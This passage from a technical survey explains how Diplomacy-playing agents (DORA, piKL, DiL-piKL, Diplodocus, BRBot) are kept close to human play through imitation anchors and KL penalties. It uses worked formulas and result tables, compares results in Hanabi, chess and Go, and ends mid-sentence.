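Anthony and colleagues kept human play in training for longer. Their agent samples candidate actions and possible moves by the other players, then picks the candidate with the best average value. Half of the candidates always come from the human imitation policy. Two of their three training methods are forms of fictitious play, in which an agent responds to the average of its opponents' past policies instead of only the latest one. The first of those past policies is this imitation policy, so the agent never entirely stops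 practicing against it, although it does so less often as training goes on. Anthony and colleagues adopted fictitious play mainly to stop the agent from cycling between strategies, while Bakhtin and colleagues later described it as a way to reduce drift.

All three methods produced agents that scored more than an equal share in games against six DipNets. Those scores soon leveled off, while the agents' scores against a mixture of trained agents kept rising. Much of what the agents learned later in training evidently did not help them against imitations of people.

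The ranking of the two versions of fictitious play also depended on their opponents. One copy of the second version scored 22.4% against six of the first, while one copy of the first scored only 4.5% against six of the second. Against six DipNets, however, the first version did better, scoring 26.4% to the second's 19.4%. This is probably because the first version's network learns to reproduce the average of all its past responses, including early ones from when it still played much like a person.

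### Freezing the proposals

The clearest measurements of drift come from the 2021 DORA paper. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called HumanDNVI with DORA's method, without the double-oracle step, but first trained both networks on human games. They also trained a variant with a frozen proposal network. In that variant's training games, the original imitation policy proposed every candidate action, so the copies of the agent could choose only among actions that a person might plausibly consider. A second proposal network learned from the search results as usual, but the agent used it only in test games.

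| Agent | Training updates | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanDNVI | 100,000 | 30.6% | 20.5% |
| HumanDNVI | 300,000 | 25.3% | 18.6% |
| Frozen variant | 50,000 | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| Frozen variant | 100,000 | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| Frozen variant | 300,000 | 35.9% | 28.4% |

Freezing the proposals helped a great deal. After 100,000 updates, the frozen variant scored 34.3% against six SearchBots, compared with 20.5% for HumanDNVI, whose proposals could change. Both agents scored lower as training continued. The standard errors are between 2 and 3 percentage points, so HumanDNVI's decline against SearchBots could be chance. The frozen variant's drop from 36.3% to 28.4% is more than twice the standard error of the difference, and its scores against DipNets fell by a similar amount.

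A frozen list slows the drift but cannot stop it, because the search can still choose anything on the list. Even if a person would play one candidate 60% of the time and another 1%, the search picks whichever does better against the other copies. The value network then learns from those choices.

The agents' moves also differed from human play. Jacob and colleagues found that DORA's most likely order matched the human player's 29.1% of the time, while the frozen variant's did so 37.8% of the time. Imitation networks match around 60%, although the published figures come from different sets of games. DORA's low figure is unsurprising because it never saw a human game. The frozen variant started from an imitation network and chose from human-like candidates throughout training, yet its match rate ended up closer to DORA's than to that of the network it started from.

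Even so, it did very well against SearchBots, so an agent can be poor at predicting people and still beat programs built on human data. But those programs are imperfect stand-ins for people, since Jacob and colleagues found that SearchBot's kind of search makes a policy much less accurate at predicting human moves.

### Different conventions or just a weak player?

Bakhtin and colleagues concluded in 2021 that DORA had probably converged to an equilibrium very different from the one people play. A simpler explanation for at least some of its poor results is that it may not have learned the seven-player game very well.

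Training took much more computation than in the two-player variant because games lasted four to five times as long and each equilibrium took three times as many operations. To save time, the researchers used a smaller network and left out the double-oracle step for the first part of training, but that step proved important. An agent trained from scratch without it for 300,000 updates scored 3.5% against six SearchBots and 13.6% against six DipNets. After another 60,000 updates with it, the agent scored 8.0% and 21.9%. DORA itself, with 600,000 updates, scored 11.0% and 22.8%. These scores rose with training, whereas drift would have lowered them. A longer run might well have improved on the 11.0% against SearchBots.

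The smaller network seems to matter less. For their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues retrained all three agents with a larger network and entered each in games against a varied group of other programs, most of which relied on human data. DORA scored 13%, HumanDNVI 15% and the frozen variant 20%, each with a standard error of one percentage point. With equal networks, the frozen proposals still gave a clear advantage, while starting from human data without them added only about two points. Experts who reviewed DORA's games with people also saw plain tactical blunders that a difference in conventions can't explain.

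So ordinary weakness is probably part of the reason DORA scored only 11.0% among SearchBots, though the published results do not show how much. It does not explain why SearchBot scored 1.1% among DORAs, or why two runs of the same program did so badly against each other. Too little training also cannot explain why the frozen variant got worse as it trained more.

A comparison with Anthony and colleagues also favors the explanation based on conventions. They tested separate training runs of the same method against each other, and a lone agent trained with their strongest method scored 12.7%, close to an equal share. Those runs all started from human play and kept drawing half of their candidates from it. DORA's two runs had no such common source. This comparison is only suggestive, because the agents differed in other ways too and Bakhtin and colleagues compared only two runs of DORA.

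The evidence does not establish that the conventions are equilibria. Regret matching does not guarantee an equilibrium with seven players, and even in the two-player game, where it should come close to one, an exploiter beat DORA nine times out of ten. The scores show that the agent from each run learned to rely on copies of itself, but they do not rule out that a copy could have done better by playing differently.

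## Penalizing search for departing from human play

Freezing the list of candidates slowed the drift away from human play but could not stop it, because the search, like SearchBot's, did not account for how often people choose each candidate.

Jacob and colleagues changed the search itself. Their method, piKL, subtracts a penalty from each player's score for departing from a fixed imitation policy, which they call the anchor policy. It runs while the agent is choosing its orders and needs a policy network and a value network but no further training. Other researchers had already used similar penalties during training, mostly to help agents explore.

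### The penalized score

For a player with policy π and anchor policy τ, piKL tries to maximize

U(π) = Σ π(a) × Q(a) − λ × KL(π‖τ)

where Q(a) is the expected score of action a, given how the other players act. The weight λ (lambda) sets the price of departing from human play.

The policy that maximizes U has a simple form. Multiply each action's human probability by exp(Q(a)/λ), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one:

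π*(a) = τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for Q(a), which gives λ ln(π*(a)/τ(a)) + λ ln Z, and substitute that into U. The anchor cancels out, leaving

U(π) = λ ln Z − λ × KL(π‖π*)

The player cannot change the first term. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best choice.

As λ goes to infinity, exp(Q(a)/λ) approaches 1 for every action and the player copies the anchor. As λ goes to zero, even small differences in score outweigh the human probabilities, and the player picks the highest-scoring action.

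Suppose a player has two options. People choose the usual action 90% of the time, and its expected score is 0.20. They choose the rare one 10% of the time, and its expected score is 0.25. Under π*, the ratio of the two probabilities is

π*(rare) / π*(usual) = (0.1/0.9) × exp(0.05/λ)

At λ = 0.1 the exponential is about 1.65, so the ratio is 0.18 and the player chooses the rare action 15.5% of the time. At λ = 0.01 the exponential is about 148, and the player chooses the rare action 94.3% of the time. The two actions are equally likely when exp(0.05/λ) = 9, so λ = 0.05/ln 9, or about 0.023.

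Now suppose people choose the rare action once in a million times. The crossing point falls to 0.05/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.0036. The action has become 100,000 times rarer, but λ only has to be about six times smaller for the player to prefer it.

A rare action becomes more likely than the usual one when its expected score is higher by more than λ × ln(τ(usual)/τ(rare)). The table gives this threshold.

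| The usual action is more common by a factor of | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.220 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.691 | 0.069 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.382 | 0.138 | 0.014 |

At λ = 0.1, a player would need a lead of 1.382 to prefer a one-in-a-million action, which is impossible because Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.001, a gain of 1.4 percentage points is enough. Because the penalty grows only logarithmically as actions become rarer, a penalized agent can still play moves that people almost never make if the expected gain is large enough.

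piKL penalizes a novel move equally whether the move is good because of the rules or because a partner responds in a new way. But it penalizes every player in the search, including the partner. If an attack needs a support order that people rarely give, the simulated partner will usually not give it either, which lowers the attack's Q, while an attack that works whatever the others do keeps its full value.

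### From hedge to piKL

The formula for π* requires a known Q, but each player's Q depends on what the other six do, who are also adjusting their policies. The search therefore has to find all seven policies together, by repeating the turn many times as SearchBot does.

Jacob and colleagues replaced SearchBot's regret matching with a similar procedure called hedge. After each repetition, the program works out what every action would have scored on average against the orders the other players have drawn so far. With Q(a) now standing for that running average, hedge sets

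π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/κ)

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and κ (kappa) is a temperature. At a high temperature the player chooses almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action with the best average. The temperature falls as the repetitions go on. Hedge has the same convergence guarantees as regret matching.

The modified update, in the notation that Bakhtin and colleagues adopted in 2022, is

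π(a) ∝ exp((Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ))

The anchor now adds a bonus for common actions, and the denominator never falls below λ. When κ is close to zero, the exponent is Q(a)/λ + ln τ(a), and exponentiating it gives τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), the same form as π*.

In the example above with λ = 0.01, suppose the player's score has a standard deviation of 0.1 across repetitions. With Jacob and colleagues' settings, κ would be 0.03 after one repetition, 0.01 after nine and about 0.0013 after 512, the number they ran. If the averages stayed at 0.20 and 0.25, the probability of the rare action would rise from 67% to 80% to 92%, approaching 94.3%. The agent's final policy is the average of its policies over all the repetitions.

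### Players who make mistakes

If the anchor gives every action the same probability, τ drops out of the formula and π(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/λ). When all players behave this way and each responds to how the others actually play, the result is a quantal response equilibrium, which the economists McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. It describes players who make mistakes, but make serious ones much less often than minor ones.

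A player like this would choose the better of the two actions in the example 62% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 99.3% at λ = 0.01. With the human anchor, the figures were 15.5% and 94.3%. The difference comes from habit, which piKL adds to the economists' model. People may prefer an action for reasons that its expected score does not capture.

*Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) gives an equivalent definition of a quantal response equilibrium as an ordinary equilibrium of a game that also rewards players for being unpredictable. This fits piKL's formula, because penalizing departures from a uniform policy is the same as rewarding randomness.

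The weight determines how many mistakes the players make. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a game in which two players take turns adding 1 or 2 to a number, and whoever reaches 7 wins. At a weight of 0.03, the equilibrium is close to perfect play, while at 1.0 the players spread their choices more evenly.

Players in a quantal response equilibrium keep making mistakes, which a strong opponent can exploit. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, developed a faster way to compute these equilibria. Their method also pulls policies toward an anchor. *NashDreamer* (2026) points out that if the anchor is uniform and never changes, the method cannot reach an ordinary equilibrium, so its policies remain somewhat exploitable.

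### What the theorems establish

Jacob and colleagues proved that a piKL player has no regret under the penalized score. This means that, whatever the other players do, its average score over many repetitions ends up at least as good as if it had used the best single policy throughout. Its total shortfall relative to that policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so the average shortfall shrinks to zero.

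They also proved a limit on how far the player can move from the anchor. In the long run, KL(π‖τ) is at most D/λ, where D is the range of possible scores. This limit is loose. In Diplomacy D is 1, so at λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, and a player who always chose an action that people play once in 22,000 times would still be within it. At λ = 0.001 the limit is 1,000, which rules out almost nothing. In the two-action example, the actual divergence is only 0.015 at λ = 0.1 and about 2 at λ = 0.01.

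In two-player zero-sum games, the average policies also come close to an equilibrium of the original, unpenalized game. Neither player can gain more than λ × ln(1/p) by deviating, where p is the anchor's probability for its least likely action. If p is one in a million, this bound is 0.014 at λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.1 it is 1.4, which is more than any player could gain if scores run from 0 to 1. The equilibrium guarantee is therefore useful only when λ is small, while λ must be large for the limit on distance from the anchor to be useful.

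In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues added that the penalized version of a two-player zero-sum game has exactly one equilibrium. They proved that piKL's current policies, not just their average, converge to it.

None of these results proves that the agent will cooperate well with people. Even with the penalty, a game in which players share interests can have several equilibria. In the game where two allies attack in the north or the south, suppose the anchor is the human policy, with 95% of people going north, and λ is 0.1. If both allies always go south, each scores 1.2 minus a penalty of 0.1 × ln(1/0.05), or about 0.90. If both always go north, each scores about 0.99. The human convention now scores higher, but a player who switches to the north alone scores almost nothing, so attacking in the south nearly every time is still an equilibrium. This equilibrium disappears only when λ is above about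 0.19.

A search that starts near the human policy would go north in this game, because simulated partners would mostly be there. But that depends on the starting point, and the theorems do not guarantee it.

They also take the anchor and the scores as given. If the imitation network predicts human play inaccurately, the agent will stay close to those inaccurate predictions. If the value network's estimate for a position is wrong, the search will find a good solution to a game with incorrect payoffs.

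### Only thirty candidates

The Diplomacy agent has a second limit on novelty. Like SearchBot, it searches only a short list of likely actions from the imitation network. The list has about 3.5 actions per unit, up to 30 per player, so a player with three units gets around ten. The agent cannot choose an action outside this list, even when λ is zero.

For very rare actions, this limit matters more than the penalty. A one-in-a-million action that raises the score by 0.05 would become the agent's first choice if λ were below 0.0036, but the network would propose it only about once in a million draws. Jacob and colleagues' agent had no equivalent of DORA's double-oracle step, which adds strong actions that the network has missed.

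The list can also leave out actions that people would easily find, as an earlier agent's list did with Austria's attack on Tyrolia.

### Chess and Go

In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues did not need a new algorithm, because the tree search in programs like AlphaZero already contains a penalty of this kind. The search explores possible continuations one path at a time. At each position, it follows the move with the highest value of

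Q(a) + c × τ(a) × √N / (n(a) + 1)

where n(a) is how often it has tried move a, N is the total number of tries, and τ comes from a policy network. The second term favors moves that the network considers likely and the search has not tried much. The program then chooses moves in proportion to how often the search tried them.

In 2020 Grill and colleagues proved that these proportions approximately maximize expected score minus λ × KL(τ‖π), with λ about c/√N when there are many more tries than legal moves. AlphaZero's τ comes from self-play, but Jacob and colleagues used networks that imitate people, and varied c. Because the divergence is the reverse of piKL's, which is KL(π‖τ), the penalty is large when the search abandons a move that people make.

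They ran the search with 50 tries per move and measured how often its top choice matched the human player's move. For chess, they used the strongest Maia network and games by players rated 1900 to 1999. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016.

| Setting | Chess accuracy | Chess win rate against the network alone | Go accuracy | Go win rate against the network alone |
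|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| c = 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Accuracy rose by at most about one percentage point, but the standard error is only about 0.1. The search that predicted people better also won far more games. An earlier chess study had found that search made predictions worse. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to the settings, because that study used a standard engine's settings while they tried other values of c.

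Search seems to add planning that imitation networks lack, since the gains were larger for stronger players and, among them, in longer games. The best setting improved accuracy by 0.2 points for players rated around 1100 and by 1.1 points for those around 1900. For the stronger group, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player and 15 extra seconds per move, though the second figure has a standard error of about half a point.

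Strength alone does not make a program predict people well. A superhuman version of KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, matched human moves only about 43% of the time. Its developers have since used human data too. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists a July 2024 network that predicts the moves of players of all ranks and from different periods, partly so that users can make the program play more like a person.

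Win rates kept rising as c fell, even after accuracy began to drop. In these two-player zero-sum games, weighting human play more heavily made the program weaker, at least over this range.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues compared piKL with two agents, one using hedge and the other regret matching, that had the same networks and candidate lists but no penalty. Each agent played 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy, which was also piKL's anchor. The researchers also ran games with all seven players drawn at random from a pool of eight agents. The pool contained the piKL agent, the regret-matching agent, the imitation policy and five older programs, including SearchBot and DipNet.

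| Agent | Alone against six imitation policies | In the mixed pool | Regret-matching agent in the same pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| piKL, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% | 36.8% |
| piKL, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| piKL, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| piKL, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| piKL, λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| Hedge, no penalty | 46.5% | 31.7% | 32.2% |

At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did and was clearly stronger. It scored 21.1%, while the imitation policy would average 14.3% in the same seat. Jacob and colleagues give piKL's score as 1.4 times the imitation policy's. But search without a penalty scored more than twice as much as piKL, so keeping all of the imitation policy's accuracy gave up most of the benefit of searching.

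At λ = 0.001, piKL's accuracy was about 6% higher than that of unpenalized search, and it scored 52.7% against the imitation policies, compared with 46.5% for hedge and 46.2% for regret matching. The standard errors are 1.7 percentage points, so the difference in scores is unlikely to be due to chance. Since the agents chose from the same kind of candidate list, the higher accuracy came from the penalty.

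The opponents in that test suit piKL particularly well, because they play exactly the policy that the penalty pulls toward. In the mixed pool, piKL led regret matching by only 1.6 points (32.9% to 31.3%), with a standard error of 0.7 on each score. That gap could easily be chance, especially since λ = 0.001 was the best of five values tested and piKL was not ahead at any of the other four. The pool results show that a mild penalty did not weaken the agent, but they are not enough to show that it made the agent stronger.

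Unlike in chess and Go, search did not clearly improve on the imitation policy's accuracy at any λ. No people played in these tests.

### Hanabi

In the full version of Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other limited hints and try to play cards of each color in order, for a maximum of 25 points. If they make three mistakes, they score zero. Players need conventions about what a hint means, so the game is a good test of a penalty for departing from human play.

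Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation network on about 236,000 two-player games from an online site. They then added SPARTA, an existing search method that estimates the value of each move by assuming that the partner follows a known policy, in this case the imitation network. They combined these estimates with human probabilities using the formula for π*. In the score columns below, both players used the method in that row.

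| Setting | Human moves predicted | Average score, drawing moves from the policy | Average score, always playing the likeliest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 25.3% | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 | 22.9 |
| λ = 10 | 63.7% | 15.2 | 22.0 |
| Imitation network alone | 63.6% | 8.8 | 19.7 |

These λ values are larger than those for Diplomacy because Hanabi scores run up to 25 instead of 1. At λ = 10, the search predicted human moves as well as the imitation network did and scored much higher. Much of the gain, from 8.8 to 15.2, came from avoiding the occasional disasters caused by drawing moves at random from the imitation policy. When both agents always play their most likely move, the score rises only from 19.7 to 22.0.

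A light penalty also worked better than no penalty. Without one, the average score was 22.8 when one player searched and the other followed the imitation network, but it fell to 20.0 when both searched. Each player's search modeled its partner as following the network, which was no longer true. At λ = 0.5, the score rose from 23.1 to 23.7 when the second player also searched, because the penalty kept both players close enough to the network for that model to remain roughly correct.

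*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), a follow-up on Hanabi, gives the same explanation. It also uses different values of λ to imitate people of different skill levels, since a smaller λ produces a stronger player that is less like the average person.

The unpenalized search also did poorly because it relied on a network to guess the hidden cards, and that network had learned only from games between imitation policies. When exact calculations replaced those guesses, an unpenalized searcher paired with the imitation network scored 23.5 instead of 22.8. That is close to the best penalized result, so the penalty was partly making up for unreliable guesses.

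### Why a penalty can make an agent stronger

If an agent had the exact value of every action, penalizing it for departing from human play could only lower its score. Diplomacy agents have to estimate these values, using a simulation of the other players and networks trained on human games. The estimates are most reliable when play stays close to those games.

An unpenalized search picks the candidate with the highest estimated value, so it tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated. At λ = 0.001, an action that people choose a thousand times less often than the usual one needs an estimated value 0.007 higher to overtake it. This penalty is too small to block a real improvement of a few percentage points, but it filters out many apparent improvements that are only estimation errors.

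The penalty also makes the simulated opponents more realistic. Without it, they choose whatever scores best in the search, even if people rarely would. An agent that prepares for those choices can miss what its neighbors are about to do. This matters less in two-player zero-sum games such as chess and Go, where the penalty reduced playing strength.

An imitation network is not the most realistic model of human play either, because it sometimes blunders where a person would not. Suppose it gives a 5% probability to an order that lowers the expected score by 0.2. At λ = 0.1, piKL reduces that probability to about 0.7%, but a difference of 0.01 between two reasonable orders changes their relative probability by only about 10%. The search therefore makes large mistakes much less likely while mostly preserving habitual choices, which would explain how λ = 0.1 could improve the score without hurting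 accuracy.

Jacob and colleagues did not measure how much each of these effects contributed in Diplomacy. Their method uses one λ for every player in the search, so lowering it to let the agent take advantage of good unusual moves also makes the simulated opponents less human.

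## Building the penalty into self-play training

piKL changes how an agent chooses among actions, but it still needs a value network to estimate what each action leads to. Jacob and colleagues built theirs from human games and the imitation policy, and the search had no way to correct its errors. In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues put the penalty into self-play training as well, so that the networks could improve without drifting away from human play. They also replaced the single λ with a range of values, because different players stick to human habits to different degrees.

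### Why better search was not enough

Human games provide little information for training a value network. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a later Meta agent that also negotiates in written messages. The human game data for Cicero contained only about 100,000 final results. A game's result depends on everything that happens after a given position, so it is a very noisy estimate of that position's value.

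Jacob and colleagues used simulation to reduce the noise in the value estimates. They took positions from human games, had the imitation policy play on for four to eight phases, and trained a new value network to predict the old network's estimate of the resulting position. The new estimates are based on everyone playing like the imitation policy, which blunders more often than people do.

This matters most where a player has to be accurate for several turns. A stalemate line is a chain of units that no attacker can break as long as the defenders keep giving the right orders. Suppose they need the right orders eight turns in a row, and the imitation policy finds them 95% of the time. The line then survives with a probability of 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and the value network learns to rate it as unreliable. In an earlier example, piKL with λ = 0.1 cut the probability of a costly order from 5%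 to 0.7%, and at that rate the line holds about 94% of the time. Searching the current turn can improve that turn's orders, but the value network's estimates still reflect the later blunders.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested whether a better search could make up for this. They gave an agent policy and value networks trained by imitation, then compared its scores in a mixed population of programs using either hedge, which has no penalty, or their new penalized search. They report no improvement from the penalty in the text but a slight one in the chart's caption. When the agent instead used networks from penalized self-play, the penalized search scored much higher than hedge. The small or absent gain with imitation-trained networks fits Jacob and colleagues' pool games, where search with the best λ outscored unpenalized search by less than two percentage points.

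Tests with Cicero's components also suggest that the value network limited performance. Brown and colleagues found that a value network from penalized self-play gave better results than networks trained by imitation, among programs that chose their orders independently, as no-press agents do. Cicero used a modified form of this training. When they replaced its trained networks with a value function learned only from human games, its average score against six imitation agents fell from 32.0% to 25.8%.

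### A population of players

The new search, DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), repeats the turn many times, as piKL does. In each repetition, every player first draws a λ from a fixed list called the λ distribution, then calculates a policy with the piKL formula for that λ and draws an action from it. All λ values share the same running average score for each action, so using several values adds little computation.

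Each λ stands for a type of player. Brown and colleagues interpret λ as the advantage in expected score that multiplies a player's odds of choosing the better action by e (about 2.7), relative to human habit. That advantage is ten percentage points at λ = 0.1 but only a hundredth of a percentage point at λ = 0.0001, so the second type nearly always picks the action with the highest expected score.

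A mixture of types can describe behavior that no single λ can. Suppose people choose two orders equally often in general, and in some position one of them is worse by 0.02. A λ = 0.1 player picks the worse order 45% of the time and a λ = 0.01 player 12% of the time, so a population with half of each picks it 28% of the time. A single λ of about 0.022 gives the same 28%. Now suppose the order is worse by 0.2:

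| Cost of the worse order | Half λ = 0.1, half λ = 0.01 | Everyone at λ = 0.022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 28% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0.01% |

With a single λ, a model that predicts the right frequency of small mistakes predicts almost no large ones. A mixture of λ values includes some players who still make large mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that including these players may make the model more robust to different playing styles and situations.

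### The assumed λ and the played λ

Imitating people accurately can be a poor strategy, because if most people overlook a strong attack, the agent will overlook it too. DiL-piKL therefore uses one set of λ values to predict play and another λ to choose the agent's own orders.

During the search, every player, including the agent, draws λ from the distribution. The other players do not know the agent's type, so in the simulation they should respond to the full range of things it might do. When the search ends, the agent picks its real orders with a fixed low λ.

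At the extremes, the two settings produce three familiar strategies:

| | Others assumed to play like people (high λ) | Others assumed to maximize their score (low λ) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays a high λ** | Imitation | Imitation |
| **Agent plays a low λ** | Best response to imitation | Equilibrium |

piKL's single λ could only move the agent between equilibrium and imitation. With DiL-piKL, the agent can expect human habits from others while ignoring them itself, and Bakhtin and colleagues chose a point near that combination. They assume that others range from close to human to close to optimal, and have the agent respond with almost no penalty on itself.

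In the earlier example, the usual action was worth 0.20 and the rare one 0.25. An agent playing with λ = 0.0001 takes the rare action almost every time, but it can still predict that a neighbor in the same position would probably choose the usual one.

In actual games, Bakhtin and colleagues used these settings for both versions of their agent, Diplodocus:

| | Assumed λ, all equally likely | Played λ |
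|---|---|---|
| First turn | 0.01, 0.032, 0.1, 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Later turns | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The stronger pull on the first turn makes the agent's openings more varied and closer to those people choose. An action that people play 1,000 times less often than the usual one needs an expected lead of 0.069 to overtake it on the first turn, but only 0.0007 on later turns.

From the second turn on, the penalty hardly restrains the agent's own choice, so the agent's compatibility with people has to come mainly from its predictions of the other players, the list of candidate actions, and a value network that estimates outcomes under continued human-like play.

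### What the convergence theorem covers

Bakhtin and colleagues proved that piKL's no-regret guarantee holds for each type in DiL-piKL, and that the policies still converge in two-player zero-sum games. Because the players do not know each other's λ, the policies converge to a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which every type plays the best penalized response to the opponent's average policy across all types.

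The expected KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks roughly in proportion to ln T/(λT), where T is the number of repetitions. For a given T, this guarantee is weaker when λ is smaller, so it is weakest for the types that play closest to optimally.

Like the earlier result for piKL, the convergence theorem does not cover seven-player Diplomacy. It also assumes fixed payoffs, whereas in self-play training the payoffs come from a value network that keeps changing. Bakhtin and colleagues do not prove that the whole process converges.

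### The training loop

The full method, RL-DiL-piKL, keeps most of DORA's training loop but starts from human data. Bakhtin and colleagues first trained imitation networks on roughly 46,000 games from webdiplomacy.net. They included games with and without messages and marked the type in the network's input, so that they could later set it to no-press play. They trained only on the actions of the top half of rated players and skipped turns where the site had entered a default action because a player ran out of time.

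The researchers also randomly shuffled the names of the seven powers during training. The input marks where each power may build units, so a position in which France and England have swapped everything is the same position with different labels. Each position can therefore be labeled in 5,040 ways, which helps a network generalize from a limited number of games.

The resulting imitation policy has two uses. One copy stays fixed for all of training as the anchor policy. Another becomes the starting point of the policy proposal network, which will change. The value network also starts from its imitation-trained version. Copies of the agent then play games against each other, and on each turn the program goes through these steps:

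1. The proposal network suggests up to 50 candidate actions for each player.
2. DiL-piKL repeats the turn 256 times with those candidates. It scores the results with the current value network and penalizes departures from the anchor.
3. The program draws a λ at random from the distribution and picks the action to play from that type's policy. As in DORA's training, it sometimes tries a random candidate instead.
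4. It saves the position, the policy for a randomly drawn λ and the players' expected scores.

Meanwhile, the training program adjusts the proposal network to match the saved policies and the value network to predict the saved scores. The games then use the updated networks.

Diplodocus differs from the earlier agents in only a few respects:

| Agent | Networks at the start | Source of candidates in training | Penalty in the search |
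|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Untrained | Changing proposal network, plus double oracle | None |
| HumanDNVI | Imitation | Changing proposal network | None |
| HumanDNVI, frozen proposals | Imitation | Original imitation policy | None |
| Diplodocus | Imitation | Changing proposal network | Toward the original imitation policy |

The candidate actions can change during Diplodocus's training, as they could during HumanDNVI's. But Diplodocus's search also accounts for how common each action is among human players, which HumanDNVI's search did not do, even in the variant with frozen candidates.

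The anchor has to stay fixed for this to work. If the program replaced it with the agent's latest policy after every round, the penalty would limit how fast the agent moves away from human play but not how far. In the example with the usual and the rare action, each round at λ = 0.1 multiplies the anchor's odds of the rare action by exp(0.05/0.1), or about 1.65. A fixed anchor allows that increase only once, which brings the rare action to 15.5%. With a moving anchor, the increases compound. After ten rounds the odds have grown by a factor of about 148, and the agent plays the rare action 94.3% of the time, the same as with a fixed anchor and λ = 0.01.

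### Candidates from both ends of the range

The proposal network learns from a randomly drawn type, so it learns to suggest orders from all of them. High-λ types supply the orders that people usually give, and low-λ types supply improvements on them. During a game, the agent needs the human-like orders to predict what its neighbors will do and the improved ones to find strong orders for itself.

Drawing the played actions from all the types similarly benefits the value network. Some games contain positions that follow from ordinary human play, others contain positions that only strong play would reach, and many contain both. The network is therefore trained on the kinds of positions that arise when a strong agent plays with people.

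This loop leaves out the double-oracle step that Bakhtin and colleagues built for DORA to find actions its proposal network missed. In 2022 they found the step unnecessary and attributed this to the diversity and regularization that the human anchor provides. They did not publish scores comparing training with and without the step.

Self-play can turn a rare action into a regular candidate, which search with fixed networks could not do. If the proposal network happens to suggest such an action and the search rates it highly, the low-λ types will choose it, and the network learns to suggest it more often in that position and similar ones. But random exploration only picks among actions already on the list, so only the double-oracle step searches specifically for strong orders to which the imitation network assigns almost no probability.

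### Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of Diplodocus, each with two types of player. Diplodocus-High trained with λ values of 0.1 and 0.01, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.1 and 0.0001. The 0.1 type, which both versions share, plays much like a human, while the 0.0001 type is practically free to maximize its score. Both versions use the same search settings in real games, so any difference in how they play comes from what their networks learned.

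The effect on the value network is easiest to see in the attack on Munich. Suppose, as before, that France will average 24% if Italy supports its attack and 16% otherwise, and that people give the support a quarter of the time. Suppose also that giving it raises Italy's own expected score by 0.02. The λ = 0.1 type then gives the support 29% of the time, the λ = 0.01 type 71% and the λ = 0.0001 type always. If both types in each version are equally common, the position before the attack is worth:

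| How Italy plays | Chance of support | Value to France |
|---|---|---|
| As people do | 25% | 18.0% |
| Diplodocus-High's training | 50% | 20.0% |
| Diplodocus-Low's training | 64% | 21.2% |
| No penalty | 100% | 24.0% |

The penalty reduces the error in the value estimate but does not eliminate it. Diplodocus-Low's estimate is further from human play in this example, but its training also gives it more practice against strong opponents. When Italy gains nothing by giving support, every type gives support exactly as often as people do, and the error disappears.

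Bakhtin and colleagues tracked drift by measuring how accurately each proposal network predicted human play in about 630 games held out of training. They also had each agent play alone against six copies of HedgeBot, a program that uses imitation networks and searches without a penalty. All the agents in this comparison used the same search settings during play, so the differences came from training.

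DORA and HumanDNVI moved away from human play as they trained. Diplodocus-High's accuracy stayed high while its score rose substantially, and it did far better than the other two on both measures. Its accuracy is unsurprising, since its proposal network learned throughout training from policies that were penalized for departing from the imitation policy. The rise in score is more informative, because earlier agents had grown stronger against copies of themselves without improving as much against programs built on human data.

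### BRBot and the mistakes people do not make

If the aim is to do well among people, and an imitation policy predicts people, it might seem simplest to train a best response to that policy. Bakhtin and colleagues built such an agent, BRBot, for comparison. They trained it like Diplodocus, except that in each training game one player had λ = 0 and maximized its score, while the other six had a λ so high that they simply followed the imitation policy. (The paper's list of training settings gives the two values the other way around, apparently by mistake.)

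BRBot cannot drift into private conventions as DORA did, because its partners never change. Its weakness is that it takes the imitation policy's behavior literally, including blunders that people seldom make. Suppose a surprise attack gains 0.20 if a neighbor leaves a province undefended and costs 0.01 otherwise, and the imitation policy leaves it undefended 10% of the time. The attack's expected gain is

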